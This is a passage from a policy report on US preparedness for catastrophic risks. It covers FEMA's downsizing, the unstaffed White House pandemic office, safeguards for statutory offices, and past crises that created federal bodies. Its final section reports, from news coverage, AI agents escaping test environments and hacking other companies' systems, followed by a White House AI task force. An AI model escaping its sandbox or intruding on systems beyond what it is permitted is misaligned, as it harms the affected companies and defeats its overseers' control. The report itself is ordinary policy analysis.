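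DHS also gave FEMA's remaining staff other work. A report by the House Transportation Committee Democrats describes FEMA as supporting the department's immigration enforcement campaign, and adds that FEMA confirmed this role to GAO in writing. The report is partisan, but the problem it describes would matter to any office housed in FEMA. A 2006 law forbids DHS to divert FEMA's assets or functions for the "principal and continuing use" of another part of the department. That wording still allows temporary loans of staff, and DHS could easily borrow them from a small office that had no disaster to manage.

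### A FEMA for the largest disasters

Trump's FEMA Review Council missed three deadlines before it published its report on May 7, 2026. The report recommended that states take the lead in disasters and that FEMA move to a supporting role, according to PBS. Federal officials would also measure how well each state performs, and the results could affect how much money the state receives.

A briefing by the Nevada Office of Emergency Management (2026) counted 10 recommendations and 150 action items. It told local officials to expect higher thresholds for a disaster declaration and federal help "only for truly significant events." It also listed emerging threats, supply chains that matter to national security, and continuity of government as areas of emphasis.

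In principle, a FEMA that acted only once or twice a decade would be closer to what supporters of a catastrophic risk office want than the present agency is. In June 2026 FEMA was still managing 1,079 open disaster declarations, many of them for events that a state could probably have handled. Without that backlog, it might have time to plan for the failure of the national power grid. However, FEMA's staff learn their jobs in ordinary floods and storms, and those disasters also give members of Congress a reason to fund the agency. If it acted so rarely, FEMA would have less practice and fewer defenders. It would also need a larger planning staff than the cuts have left it.

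Hamilton, confirmed by the Senate as administrator in August 2026, has begun to move in the council's direction. In September he issued a memo that set out the agency's scope and, in effect, redefined "emergency management" (Gardner 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). On October 20 he told state officials to build up enough reserves and capabilities to handle most disasters without federal help (Political Wire 2026, *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own*, relaying a Politico story).

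According to *Last Chance*, a Newsweek opinion piece by Richardson, a leaked FEMA memo goes further and would wind down routine disaster aid within six months. The piece compares the memo with the plan DHS had rejected in 2025. Richardson expects the change to take effect in the summer of 2027, if at all, and predicts that it will fail because states and members of Congress depend on the money. The description of the memo fits what Hamilton told the states in October, but Richardson is promoting a rival plan, so the six-month timetable deserves some caution.

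To save money, FEMA closed its Individual and Community Preparedness Division in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (2026). The division helped the public prepare for floods, snow and hurricanes. Closing it works against the policy of shifting responsibility away from the federal government, because people need advice on preparing for disasters more when they can expect less federal help afterward.

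### Losses at other agencies

The 2022 Act lists the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) among the agencies that should take part in the assessment. The administration cancelled more than 80% of USAID's programmes by March 2025 and moved most of what remained to the State Department that July. USAID had paid for disease surveillance in countries where new viruses are likely to emerge. It also ran the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which forecasts food shortages. The network went offline in January 2025 and partly returned a few months later. USAID has almost no staff, but it still exists in law, so the Secretary of Homeland Security is still legally required to coordinate with it.

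The intelligence agencies lost their main group for long-range forecasting. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced plans to cut the director's office by more than 40% and close the Strategic Futures Group. That group wrote *Global Trends*, the series of forecasts the Senate committee had cited in support of the 2022 bill. Gabbard's office accused the group of pursuing a political agenda in its draft of the next edition. Other analysts can still write about distant threats, but none of them is regularly assigned to look 20 years ahead.

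DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office worked on nuclear, chemical and biological attacks within the United States. Congress authorised it for five years in 2018, then extended it for short periods through spending laws. NPR reported that Richardson led efforts to cut the office before he moved to FEMA, and the administration's 2026 budget request proposed dividing its work among other parts of DHS. The office had weaknesses. Its best-known programme, a network of air samplers called BioWatch, could take up to 36 hours to detect a biological attack, and auditors had criticised it for years. Dividing up the office's work might improve some of it, but would remove one of the few offices in DHS that dealt with several catastrophic threats at once.

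The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also in DHS, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Officials argued that it had strayed from its mission by working on election disinformation. The agency mostly helps protect power, water and communications systems. A long failure of those systems is the kind of event the 2022 Act's planning provisions describe.

The administration has cut biodefence research as well as the White House staff who coordinated it. In August 2025 the health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Manufacturers can redesign these vaccines quickly for a new virus, but Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that they protect poorly against respiratory infections. Early in 2026 staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases were told to delete "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from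 its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*, which relayed a report in *Nature*. Staff expected the institute to give both subjects a lower priority. About a third of its $6.6 billion budget supports research on emerging diseases and related threats.

The institute's leaders want it to concentrate on the infectious diseases that Americans face now. That is a coherent way to spend a health budget, and it would probably bring more visible benefits each year. But under that rule, a disease that does not yet exist will always get lower priority, however many people it might kill.

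### The administration's reasons and the critics' answers

The administration's case for shrinking FEMA rests mainly on responsibility, speed and cost. Trump wants governors to manage disasters in their own states, and in June 2025 he said that a governor who couldn't handle one "shouldn't be governor", as News From The States reported. Even FEMA's defenders admit that it is slow to pay, and it spends money on events that cause only a few million dollars of damage. Richardson told NPR that having too many people is "definitely self-defeating".

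Deanne Criswell, who led FEMA under President Biden, agreed that some staff changes could improve the agency but objected to indiscriminate cuts because they would hurt the people most in need. Andrew Rumbach, who studies disaster policy at the Urban Institute, thought officials had tried to shrink FEMA without understanding everything it does. According to a June 2026 analysis covered in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*, the council's proposals would shift costs to survivors and to state and local agencies.

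Some of the cuts slowed FEMA. From June 2025 until April 2026, the Secretary of Homeland Security had to approve every contract, grant and award above $100,000. Some FEMA officials told GAO that this delayed grants. Officials in six of the ten regions had also lost staff who oversaw grants.

The case for state responsibility is strongest for ordinary disasters, because a state that expects the federal government to pay for every flood has less reason to build away from rivers. The case is much weaker for a global catastrophe. Nearly every state must balance its budget each year, so few could borrow enough to survive a long collapse in tax revenue, and neighbouring states might be unable to help. No governor can track asteroids or negotiate over nuclear weapons, and a state that paid for research on growing food with little sunlight would be paying for everyone else's benefit.

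### Why FEMA survived

By September 2026 the administration had given up on eliminating FEMA. Richardson told NPR that the change began in July 2025, when a DHS official explained that the president's council would decide the agency's future. Emergency managers from Texas and Florida, both led by Republican governors, took part in the council's meetings and wanted reform, but did not publicly call for abolition. Criswell said the administration changed course because too many communities, including Republican ones, depend on FEMA's aid.

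Other reversals followed. Under a new homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, DHS dropped the $100,000 approval rule in April 2026 and partly lifted the hiring freeze in May. FEMA began rehiring disaster workers whose contracts it had let lapse and brought back employees whom DHS had placed on leave for signing a public letter of warning. But Brown (2026) found in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* that states were still unsure how much aid to expect.

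A legal challenge also defeated an early attempt to end a major grant programme for disaster preparedness. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the plan to halve FEMA's workforce violated statutory protections (Williams, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half was unlawful*). After Hurricane Katrina, Congress had barred the homeland security secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's functions or its ability to perform them. The ruling shows that a carefully written statute can help protect an office, though thousands of people had left FEMA before the decision.

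Like FEMA, USAID had a basis in statute, but its beneficiaries lived abroad and had no governors to speak for them. Few voters would notice the loss of a group that wrote 20-year forecasts. This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. An all-hazards office would be more like the forecasting group than like FEMA, so it could not count on the kind of support that saved FEMA.

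### Whether the cuts explain the missing office

The cuts came too late to explain why the United States has no standing body. The drafters removed the interagency committee from the 2022 bill more than two years before Trump returned to office. FEMA's average workforce then grew from 22,855 employees in fiscal year 2023 to 23,863 the next year, but neither Congress nor President Biden used the larger agency to create an all-hazards office. DHS published the first assessment about ten months late during the same period, and a hiring freeze does not explain that delay.

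The cuts better explain the lack of progress since January 2025. An agency with temporary leaders, no strategic plan and an uncertain future was unlikely to take on work on supervolcanoes. But the evidence is limited, because by October 2024, before the cuts, FEMA and DHS had apparently still not written the planning annexes that the 2022 Act required.

The cuts depended on who held office, but some of their effects will last after those officials leave. FEMA lost about 5,700 employees between January 2025 and June 2026. In fiscal year 2024, a good year for hiring, it added about 1,500 more people than it lost. At that rate it would need nearly four years to return to its earlier size, and new recruits would not have the experience of the 58 senior executives who left.

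The disruption could also make reform easier. Weakened agencies have less power to resist a coordinator, and if Congress rewrites FEMA's governing law, members could add a duty to plan for global catastrophes with little extra effort. A coordinating office would not need many people. The law allows the White House pandemic office up to 25 employees, about 0.125% of FEMA's present staff. But it would be harder than in 2022 to find 25 people with the right experience, and to find agencies with enough staff to answer their questions.

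## How a White House office created by law was left without staff

The White House pandemic office (OPPR) had no staff for about a year, from mid-2025 to July 2026, although Congress had not repealed or amended the law that created it. Its history is directly relevant to whether a law would be enough to keep a broader office staffed.

### What the statute requires and what it leaves open

The U.S. Code places OPPR in the Executive Office of the President, under a director whom the president appoints without a Senate vote. The president can add up to two associate directors. The law sets no deadline for filling these posts and does not name anyone to act as director when that post is vacant.

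The director's many duties include leading a working group of the health, homeland security and defence departments and the Office of Management and Budget, and the group must meet regularly. The director must also make sure that agencies act on the lessons of exercises and past outbreaks, and must appoint a liaison to industry within 10 days of the start of a federal response to a serious biological threat. The office had to give the president a report within its first year on threats over the next five years. It also had to report to Congress's two health committees by the end of June 2024 and every two years after that.

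The law caps the office's staff at 25 but sets no minimum. It also lets the director hire consultants and borrow employees from other agencies.

OPPR opened without its own budget, according to Goodman's 2025 CNN story *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, carried by KVIA. Paul Friedrichs, its first director, estimated that OPPR needed about $6.8 million a year to carry out all its duties. Congress later gave the Executive Office of the President more money but reserved none of it for OPPR. Goodman attributed this to continuing resolutions, temporary laws that mostly hold spending at existing levels. That can only be part of the explanation, because Congress passed full-year spending laws in March 2024. Friedrichs relied on staff from other agencies, which kept paying their salaries.

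### How the office filled and emptied

President Biden opened the office on July 21, 2023, almost seven months after signing the law. It replaced the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox, and Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force general, began leading it on August 7, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023). In April 2024, Biden issued an executive order, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code, that abolished the post of White House COVID-19 coordinator and gave its duties to OPPR's director.

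Accounts of the office's size differ. NOTUS put its peak at 15 employees in 2024, Goodman at about 20 people, and a former leader of the office, writing for Think Global Health in 2025, at more than 20. The higher figures may include borrowed staff, who worked in the office but were not its employees.

Even at that size, the office did useful work. After bird flu appeared in dairy cattle in March 2024, Friedrichs held calls with the agencies involved, daily at first, then three times a week, and weekly by the end of Biden's term. The staff also wrote a playbook for biological emergencies and mapped spending on vaccines, drugs and tests across the federal government.

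Donald Trump told *Time* magazine in April 2024 that he would probably disband OPPR, saying it was expensive and pandemics were hard to predict. On his first day back in office, he signed an order that gave OPPR's director a seat on the National Security Council, but he did not fill the post. The new administration inherited six staff members, according to Think Global Health, and all had left by the end of June 2025. Friedrichs told CNN that he never had a chance to hand over the office's work.

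OPPR probably had no director from January 2025 until July 2026. Reports often say that Gerald Parker, a veterinarian with long experience in government, led the office in early 2025, and NOTUS describes him as Trump's appointee to the post. But the former OPPR leader wrote that this appointment never happened and that Parker was instead the National Security Council's senior director for biosecurity, the title Goodman also gives. When Parker resigned in July 2025, the council's biosecurity unit was empty as well.

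### The effort to rebuild in 2026

The White House began to restore staff when several outbreaks were under way, including an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In early July 2026 Sara Brenner came to OPPR on loan from the health department. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the National Security Council. Former officials told NOTUS that both were well qualified, but one of the officials said nobody could run the office "as an army of one".

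In August the Washington Post described an effort to strengthen biological defences because officials feared that artificial intelligence could help people make deadly pathogens. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the story, as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Former officials told the Post that as many as 30 people in the White House had worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term, a figure that presumably includes National Security Council staff. After the cuts, at times nobody worked on it full-time. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field.

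The administration's interest grew in the spring of 2026, after new AI models proved able to break into computer networks. OpenAI then gave the White House and about six agencies a series of briefings on biological risks. Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House's cybersecurity office and a senior health official. Scientists still disagree about how soon AI could make a biological attack much easier, though researchers have already used AI to engineer new viruses that infect bacteria. The Post's story gives no figure for new hires, so it is better evidence of renewed interest than of a rebuilt staff.

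Brenner's appointment to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on November 30 meant that OPPR would soon lose its leader again. The FDA's outgoing acting head had yet to hand over the role but would "soon leave", according to *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief* (Bettelheim, 2026). Neither that story nor the Associated Press story *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (ABC News, 2026) named a successor at OPPR.

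### Why nobody could force the White House to fill it

Presidents have wide freedom to organise the people who advise them. Congress can create an adviser's post, but it cannot make a president listen to whoever holds it. A director whom the president ignores has little influence over the departments, so the OPPR statute depends on a president who wants the advice.

A president can also control an office through its funding. An administration can leave the office out of its budget request, so that Congress has to add the money. It can also withhold money that Congress has approved. A 1974 law restricts this, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued. Congress had never set money aside for OPPR, so the White House had no dedicated funding to withhold.

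Borrowed staff made the office even easier to empty. They had jobs elsewhere, and their home agencies paid them, so most could leave without anyone dismissing them. The office's leader was also easy to lose. The health department lent Brenner to OPPR in July, and within five months the health secretary had chosen her for another job.

Almost no one can sue to have the office staffed. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. An empty pandemic office slightly raises a risk that everyone shares, and judges usually leave that kind of harm to the political process. Members of Congress face a similar barrier. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that six of them could not sue over a law they believed weakened Congress's power. Even a plaintiff with a personal injury would have trouble, because the statute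 sets no deadline for appointing a director and no minimum staff. Biden's 2024 order would not help either, because it includes the usual clause saying it creates no enforceable rights.

Requests for documents are an exception, since a person can sue an agency that refuses one. In July 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) asked OPPR and the health department for their pandemic plans, records of interagency meetings and Brenner's messages about emerging diseases. OPPR's records are open to such requests but the National Security Council's are not, so moving the work to the council weakens one of the few legal tools outsiders have.

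Presidential control over White House staff cannot be the main reason that no all-hazards body exists. It did not stop Congress from creating OPPR, and Congress took no step towards an all-hazards equivalent while OPPR was working in 2023 and 2024. But if Congress did pass a similar statute for all hazards, a president could still leave the new office without staff.

### Whether other councils cover the work

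According to the White House, the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council share OPPR's work. Combining the work has some outside support. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, a reply to the Post's story, argues that a separate OPPR had divided pandemic preparedness from the rest of biodefence, and that a new administration's reorganisation is not in itself a sign of worse preparation. Raj Panjabi, who ran the National Security Council's biodefence work under Biden, also saw advantages in that council's strong policymaking process and its access to a separate computer system.

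Senator Patty Murray, who co-wrote the OPPR law, objected that Congress had deliberately made the office separate and answerable to lawmakers. Her objection was legal and political, and the White House councils could still do the practical work well with enough staff, but the Atlantic Council concluded that they had too few. It recommended putting the national security adviser in charge of biodefence and adding staff to the National Security Council.

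Missed deadlines support that judgement. In May 2025 Trump ordered new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days. The administration released its policy on July 28, 2026, according to HHS's *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026), nearly nine months after the last deadline. A revised policy on screening the buyers of genetic material, due in August 2025, had not appeared a year later. A former official told NOTUS that the research rules were late because the people working on them kept changing. The White House told the Post that it was strengthening a Biden-era policy, which it called inadequate despite all the staff devoted to it. Some of the delay may reflect disagreement over the rules, but councils with few specialists would find such disagreement harder to settle.

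### Two earlier cases

The first Trump administration had already reorganised White House work on pandemics in May 2018, when John Bolton, then national security adviser, merged the National Security Council's directorate for global health security and biodefence into a larger one that also covered the spread of weapons. The directorate's head, Timothy Ziemer, left the White House. No statute protected the unit, so Bolton did not need Congress's permission. Biden restored it in January 2021, and the second Trump administration shut it again.

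After COVID-19 arrived, Beth Cameron, the unit's first head, argued that losing it had slowed the government's response. Tim Morrison, who took charge of the merged directorate in 2018, replied in *The Washington Post* that he had inherited a strong staff. He credited them with drafting the 2018 biodefence strategy and coordinating the American response to Ebola in Congo. Cameron and Morrison were both defending their own records. But if Morrison is right, the unit kept more of its expertise through the 2018 merger than OPPR did in 2025, even though only OPPR was established by statute.

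Congress has also stopped funding one of its own offices without repealing the law that created it. It set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office and appointed its director for a six-year term. The office published about 750 reports and by the end cost around $22 million a year. Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, promised to cut Congress's own spending and ended the office's funding. It closed in September 1995.

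Congress has never repealed the 1972 law. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee proposed $6 million to restart the office, but the final spending law left the money out. The president had no part in running this office, so moving a body out of the White House may protect it from the president but does not protect it from Congress.

### Features meant to protect an office

People who design federal offices often recommend five protections. Each has a mixed record, and some would make the president less likely to use the office.

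| Feature | Example | What happened | Likely cost in access to the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed head | National cyber director; director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | The cyber director won confirmation in August 2025; the administration dismissed the confirmed CDC director that month | Moderate |
| Fixed term | Directors of the Office of Technology Assessment (six years) and the FBI (ten years) | Congress closed the first office; Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey less than four years into his term | High |
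| Own budget line | National cyber director; Office of Technology Assessment | Money let the cyber office hire; Congress deleted the other office's funding | Low |
| Reports to Congress | OPPR | A report fell due in June 2026, when the office had no staff | Low to moderate |
| Home outside the White House | The health department's preparedness administration (ASPR) | It kept its staff and programmes | High |

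The national cyber director is the best evidence that requiring Senate confirmation helps keep a White House office staffed. The White House's *Office of The National Cyber Director* page records Sean Cairncross's confirmation on August 2, 2025 and a national cyber strategy in March 2026. OPPR, also in the White House, had no staff for nearly all of that time. A post that requires confirmation gives senators a reason to ask when the president will nominate someone. But the administration also cared more about cybersecurity than about pandemics, so the comparison cannot show how much confirmation contributed.

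Senate confirmation does not guarantee that an agency's director will stay in office. The 2022 law that created OPPR also addressed how the CDC director is appointed, according to *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (Sekar, 2023). Under the U.S. Code, the CDC director now needs Senate approval, though the OPPR director does not. The administration dismissed the confirmed CDC director, Susan Monarez, after she clashed with Kennedy over vaccine policy. The head of the National Institutes of Health then ran both agencies, according to The Washington Times (2026).

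The need for Senate confirmation can also leave a post without a permanent holder for longer. Trump withdrew a nominee for the FDA in November 2026 as Republican support weakened, and a Democratic Senate will make later confirmations harder. Acting heads can typically serve up to 210 days, so the FDA may have several in a row. Confirmed officials also testify regularly before Congress, while presidents usually try to keep their personal advisers' advice confidential. A president may therefore confide less in someone senators can question under oath.

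A fixed term offers limited protection because a president can still dismiss most officials before it ends. Congress can try to forbid dismissal without good cause, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such a restriction for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. If the term ran past an election, a new president could also stop consulting an adviser chosen by a predecessor.

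Of the possible remedies, a separate budget line would reduce an office's access to the president the least, and OPPR lacked one. The first national cyber director took office in July 2021 but could hire few people until an infrastructure law provided $21 million that November. With a third of that sum, OPPR could have employed its own staff instead of borrowing them. But dedicated money can't make a president appoint a director, and opponents in Congress could remove it by deleting a single figure.

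Required reports give congressional committees a fixed date to ask questions. OPPR's June 2026 report fell due about a week before Brenner's appointment. The law sets no penalty for missing a report, so the requirement works only if a committee chair follows up.

The best evidence for placing the office outside the White House is the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which in October 2026 was recruiting members for two advisory boards, one of them on biodefence. But its head reports to the health secretary, who may not pass a warning on to the president. The head of an all-hazards office in any department would likewise report to a secretary who might not pass a warning on.

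Congress could keep a small office in the White House and protect it with a stricter law that requires a minimum number of permanent employees, sets a deadline for naming a director and designates an official to act until one is in place. A ban on substantial cuts, like the one a judge enforced for FEMA, would give a court a specific rule to apply, if anyone could show enough personal harm to sue.

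## What past crises created and what they did not

Congress would still have to pass a stricter law for a White House office, and supporters of an all-hazards body often assume that only a disaster could persuade it to act. Disasters have led the United States to create several federal bodies since 2001. Most of them deal with the kind of disaster that prompted them, and some had been proposed before that disaster happened.

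### Policy windows and focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly act on subjects they have long ignored. He drew on 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport in the late 1970s. He concluded that three processes run mostly independently: people come to see something as a problem, specialists work on proposals, and elections and shifts in public mood make politicians more or less willing to act. Advocates can join the three during a short period called a policy window. A law is likely only if a serious problem, a ready proposal and political will come together before it closes.

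Officials rarely have time to design a new body while a policy window is open, so they usually adopt or adapt an existing proposal. The window closes once they believe they have dealt with the problem, or when they fail and turn to something else. Kingdon also described spillover, in which success on one subject makes success on a related one easier.

Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, studied the disasters that open such windows. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible greater harm in future. It must affect a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. A hurricane meets this definition, but slow climate change does not.

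Birkland compared congressional hearings on earthquakes and hurricanes. Engineers and earth scientists used earthquakes to argue for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and members of Congress mostly discussed relief. Disasters therefore seem to lead to prevention only when there are organised experts as well as victims.

Attention also fades quickly. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who called dealing with the coronavirus a top priority fell from 78% in January 2021 to 60% a year later and 26% in January 2023. Justin Gallagher (2014) found that households bought about 9% more flood insurance in the year after a large regional flood, but that the increase disappeared within about nine years. If people in flood-prone areas lose interest within a decade, members of Congress from other districts are unlikely to stay interested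 for longer.

### Five crises and their results

| Event | Proposed or actual result | Delay | Hazards covered | Legal basis | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of September 11, 2001 | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | 14 months | Terrorism first, with natural disasters and border control | Statute, November 2002 | Still operating |
| Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | A stronger FEMA within DHS | 13 months | Domestic disasters of all kinds | Statute, October 2006 | Still operating, with far fewer staff |
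| Chelyabinsk meteor, February 2013 | NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office | 35 months | Asteroids and comets | NASA decision, January 2016; statute, 2022 | Still operating |
| COVID-19, from January 2020 | White House pandemic office | 35 months to the law, 42 to the opening | Biological threats | Statute, December 2022 | Still in law, but had no staff for about a year |
| COVID-19, from January 2020 | Independent commission of inquiry | Never created | One pandemic | Part of a Senate bill | Congress dropped it in December 2022 |
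| Hacks by AI agents, disclosed from July 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Under 3 months | Artificial intelligence | Presidential announcement and a charter | 120-day window ends about February 12, 2027 |

The size of the response had little to do with the number of deaths. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and led to the Department of Homeland Security, which had about 170,000 employees, most from existing agencies. COVID-19 had killed about 1.1 million Americans when Congress created an office limited to 25 employees. The Chelyabinsk meteor also prompted a response, though it killed nobody. Americans largely agreed on who was responsible for the attacks but argued about almost every part of the pandemic response.

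### The founding of the Department of Homeland Security

A proposal for a homeland security agency existed before the September 11 attacks. In early 2001, a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman recommended combining FEMA, the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol. Representative Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill for such an agency in March 2001, but it made no progress until after the attacks.

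On October 8, 2001, 27 days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush created an Office of Homeland Security in the White House under the former Pennsylvania governor Tom Ridge. He did so by executive order, which did not need Congress. Ridge had the president's support but no control over other agencies' budgets. The White House resisted creating a new department for months, arguing that another cabinet post would not solve the problem, and declined to let Ridge testify formally before Congress.

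Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, kept pressing for a bill to create a homeland security department. Democrats on the committee he chaired approved a version in May 2002 over Republican opposition. By then Congress was also investigating what the intelligence agencies had missed before the September 11 attacks. On June 6 Bush reversed course and proposed a department even larger than Lieberman's. A few White House aides had drafted the plan in secret, so cabinet secretaries had little chance to protect their agencies.

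The House passed its bill to create the Department of Homeland Security in July 2002, but the Senate deadlocked over how much freedom the president should have to set aside union and civil service protections. Republicans campaigned on the delay and won the Senate in November. Two weeks after the election, the Senate passed the bill 90 to 9, and Bush signed it on November 25. The proposal and the public mood had been in place since the previous autumn, but the bill passed only after the president changed his position and Republicans won the election.

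DHS covers more than terrorism, but it is only a partial exception to the pattern of single-hazard bodies. Its breadth came from merging agencies that already did other work, and Hart and Rudman had planned to include FEMA before anyone knew what the next disaster would be. The 2002 law put preventing terrorism first among the department's missions. Nobody in the new department had the job of comparing terrorism with pandemics or nuclear war and moving money between them.

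### What Congress changed after Katrina

The 2002 law also weakened FEMA. It narrowed the agency's mission and gave many of its functions to the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). After the failures in New Orleans, a Senate inquiry recommended abolishing FEMA and creating a new agency inside DHS, but Congress chose to keep FEMA and reform it.

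The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act reversed many of the 2002 changes. It made FEMA a distinct body within DHS, barred the secretary from reorganising it and required its administrator to have emergency management experience. It also required the president to develop a national preparedness system.

The law that strengthened FEMA after a hurricane is the best counterexample to the idea that a crisis produces a body for only one hazard, because FEMA also covers terrorism and industrial accidents. But FEMA already existed, and Congress was fixing gaps that the hurricane had exposed in a department it had built around the previous disaster.

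Later disasters led to smaller changes. In 2013, three months after Hurricane Sandy, Congress passed a law that mainly made disaster aid faster and easier to obtain. In October 2018, after the hurricanes and fires of 2017, it passed another that also put more money into reducing future damage. The Congressional Research Service's chronology lists neither law as the origin of a new federal body.

### The asteroid and pandemic offices

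On February 15, 2013, an undetected asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave broke thousands of windows, and around 1,500 people sought medical treatment. The event fits Birkland's definition well, because the damage was modest but anyone watching the videos could imagine what a larger asteroid would do.

The meteor explains only part of what followed. NASA's spending on near-Earth objects rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, and the increase began before the explosion. In September 2014, NASA's inspector general criticised the work as loosely organised, with one official managing a collection of separate projects. NASA set up the coordination office 16 months later. The meteor probably helped the astronomers' case, but they already had a legal target for finding asteroids, a programme and a list of things to buy.

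The pandemic office followed more directly from COVID-19. The sponsors of the 2022 Act had also cited COVID-19, which is some evidence that a crisis of one kind can prompt action on other risks, since the Act covers asteroids and volcanoes as well.

### The commission that Congress did not create

The Senate bill that led to the pandemic office would also have created a 12-member task force to investigate the response to COVID-19, modelled on the 9/11 Commission. Leaders of both parties in Congress would have appointed its members. Congress left the task force out of the final spending law.

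The Bush administration opposed an independent inquiry into the September 11 attacks until victims' families campaigned for one, and Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002. The commission's report, published in July 2004, created a second opportunity for reform almost three years after the attacks. Less than five months later, Congress created the post of director of national intelligence and established the National Counterterrorism Center in law.

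An inquiry into COVID-19 was politically harder. Hundreds of thousands of people had died under each of two presidents, so neither party could expect to escape criticism. Members of Congress also disagreed about school closures, vaccine rules and whether the virus had come from a laboratory. These are plausible reasons for dropping the proposal, but it isn't clear which mattered most.

Philip Zelikow, who had directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, led a private group that had prepared for an official inquiry into the pandemic. Its 34 experts published their own findings in 2023 as *Lessons from the Covid War*, but they had no power to compel testimony or documents. A Republican-led House subcommittee later published its conclusions, and its Democratic members published separate ones. Supporters of the pandemic office never had an official bipartisan report to prompt a request for money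 or stronger powers, and the office later lost its staff.

### What prompted the Super Intelligence Force

In the latest case, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. House Democrats demanded explanations, but the White House did not create a new body that summer.

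Pressure grew in September. PBS News' *Hacks by autonomous AI agents raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) described a public debate over who is responsible for hacks by AI agents. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several more incidents from the summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, according to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026), which relayed an Associated Press story.

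The midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow development. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, also describes local opposition to data centres as a political problem for Republicans.

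On September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking others. Trump compared the agreement to a constitution and said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but did not name possible members.

The next day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Its chair, Josh Hawley, asked why AI developers shouldn't pay for damage their systems cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. The subcommittee normally oversees disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so the hearing also fits committee chairs' habit of claiming new subjects early.

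### The task force and its work

Trump announced the task force on October 4, less than three weeks after calling the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. It has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission.
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

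They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Other members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). In their report, they are to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and decide what the federal government should be responsible for.

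The members disagree on how much oversight AI needs. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles had encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. Sacks and Michael worried more that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) shows that preventing too much regulation was part of the task force's purpose from the beginning.

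The task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on October 15. That started the 120-day window, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, which puts the deadline at about February 12, 2027. The members agreed to commission a study from the president's council of science and technology advisers, covering three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
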